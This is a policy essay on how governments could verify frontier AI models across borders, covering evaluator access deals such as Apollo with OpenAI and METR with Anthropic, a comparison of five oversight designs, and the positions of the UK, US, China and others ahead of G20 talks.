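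Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a compromise can work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact another way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential.

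A report that METR published on 5 November shows that an evaluator can reach its own conclusions and still be unable to publish important evidence for them. Anthropic had invited METR, under an earlier and separate arrangement, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster.

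He has a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator, which would then have to take METR's word for nearly everything. California's draft plan would give its regulators the full findings. A foreign regulator could ask for the same, though the US government might treat detailed training information as technology that needs an export licence.

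For now, verifiers can work only with the developers' consent. A regulator could change this by making verifiers' access a condition of selling a model and giving them the right to report directly to the regulator.

### A network of networks

Kerry and colleagues would keep the existing mix of institutes, standards bodies, summits and alliances and add to it. They expect the closest cooperation among allies, because countries in broad forums like the UN share less common ground. Coalitions would start with a small core of countries and then add more.

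This design is the only one of the five that already exists, and it doesn't have to wait for the United States or China. Kerry and colleagues cite ICANN, the organisation that manages internet addresses. A US agency originally appointed its board, but the United States later gave up that role and the board became accountable to a wide range of internet users and organisations. Kerry and colleagues also admit that engineers had to add much of the internet's security afterwards. That is a worrying precedent for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

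Kerry and colleagues also argue that a network becomes more useful as it grows, roughly with the square of its membership. Ten regulators can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. The extra pairs help when each regulator knows something the others don't. If none of them has access to a developer's internal information, adding more regulators to the network won't produce more evidence.

### Three cases

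The table assumes that each design works as intended and that the developer is American. "Host" means a regulator in another country where people use the model.

| Design | Home regulator will not act | Host has no experts | Home government refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified states | Helps if the home state fears losing trade, which is doubtful for the United States | Helps a little: the host can trust certified states, but must trace AI in imports | Fails unless members will give up American AI |
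| Joint team led by the home regulator | Helps partly: hosts see the evidence and can act at home, but the leader sets the agenda | Helps if the host gets a seat or shares one | Fails: the government can exclude foreign staff |
| International inspectorate | Helps: inspectors don't answer to the home regulator, though others must impose the penalty | Helps most: every member receives the same findings | Fails: inspectors need the state's consent |
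| Private verifiers accepted abroad | Helps partly: hosts can act on a report, but the developer controls access unless a law requires it | Helps if somebody at the host can judge the report | Helps partly: a local verifier can still look, but the government may stop it from sharing results |
| Network of networks | Helps little: other regulators can only embarrass it | Helps with training and methods, but not inspection | Helps little: members can share what they already know |

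The shortage of experts is the easiest of the three problems to fix, and every design does something about it. Countries lose little by sharing expertise, so sharing it is close to the simple coordination that Verdier thinks networks do well.

An unwilling home regulator is harder to deal with. The useful designs get evidence to someone who has a reason to act on it, and they can do this without replacing the home regulator.

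No design would give a foreign inspector access if the home government refused. Private verifiers come closest because they can work inside the home country, and a host country could strengthen their role through its own law. The EU, for example, could require an American developer to have an accredited American organisation test each model and send the results to the AI Office. The developer would have to comply or leave the EU market. The US government could forbid this too, but that would be harder to justify than barring foreign inspectors, because all the testers would be American.

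If every government relied on the same two or three American evaluators, they would all be exposed to the same mistakes, so it would still be worth paying for a second verifier that uses different methods.

### Where governments stand

The British government has the most ambitious plan. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims: humans should stay in control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. Burnham expects the AI Security Institute to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami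 in December 2026.

Much of the plan is still vague. The Foreign Office said in a written answer of 27 November that it would give full details of its priorities after Miami (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The UK also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common rule would reach more developers than a British one could, but if the talks fail, the UK will have spent a year without giving its testers any legal power to demand a model. It is also asking other countries to accept duties that it doesn't impose at home.

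The United States opposes anything that looks like global regulation. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reports. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His administration has been more flexible in practice, letting British testers have new models again in October. It seems willing to make revocable arrangements with particular allies.

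Other governments are more open to an international body. A non-binding statement hosted by the Dutch government and open for endorsement calls for UN members to explore one and for reports of serious incidents to be shared. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN in September. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025, but wanted it for development and access to technology as well as safety, and hasn't offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

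Some people involved in the British talks favour a "coalition of the willing" that could start without everyone, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. They expect no major announcement in Miami and private negotiations afterwards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Whether the compact needs both countries depends on what it contains. Without them, members could still share incident reports and accept one another's evaluators, but they could not promise inspections of American or Chinese models.

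Burnham has compared his plan to the G20's response to the financial crisis, when countries agreed on principles and applied them at home. Gordon Brown chaired the group in 2009, and its results included more supervisory colleges. But by then banks had failed on both sides of the Atlantic, and the largest economies all wanted stricter supervision. With frontier AI, the United States and China would bear most of the burden of restraint. Independent assessment may be the easiest of Burnham's four aims to negotiate, because the leading American developers have already promised it to the US president.
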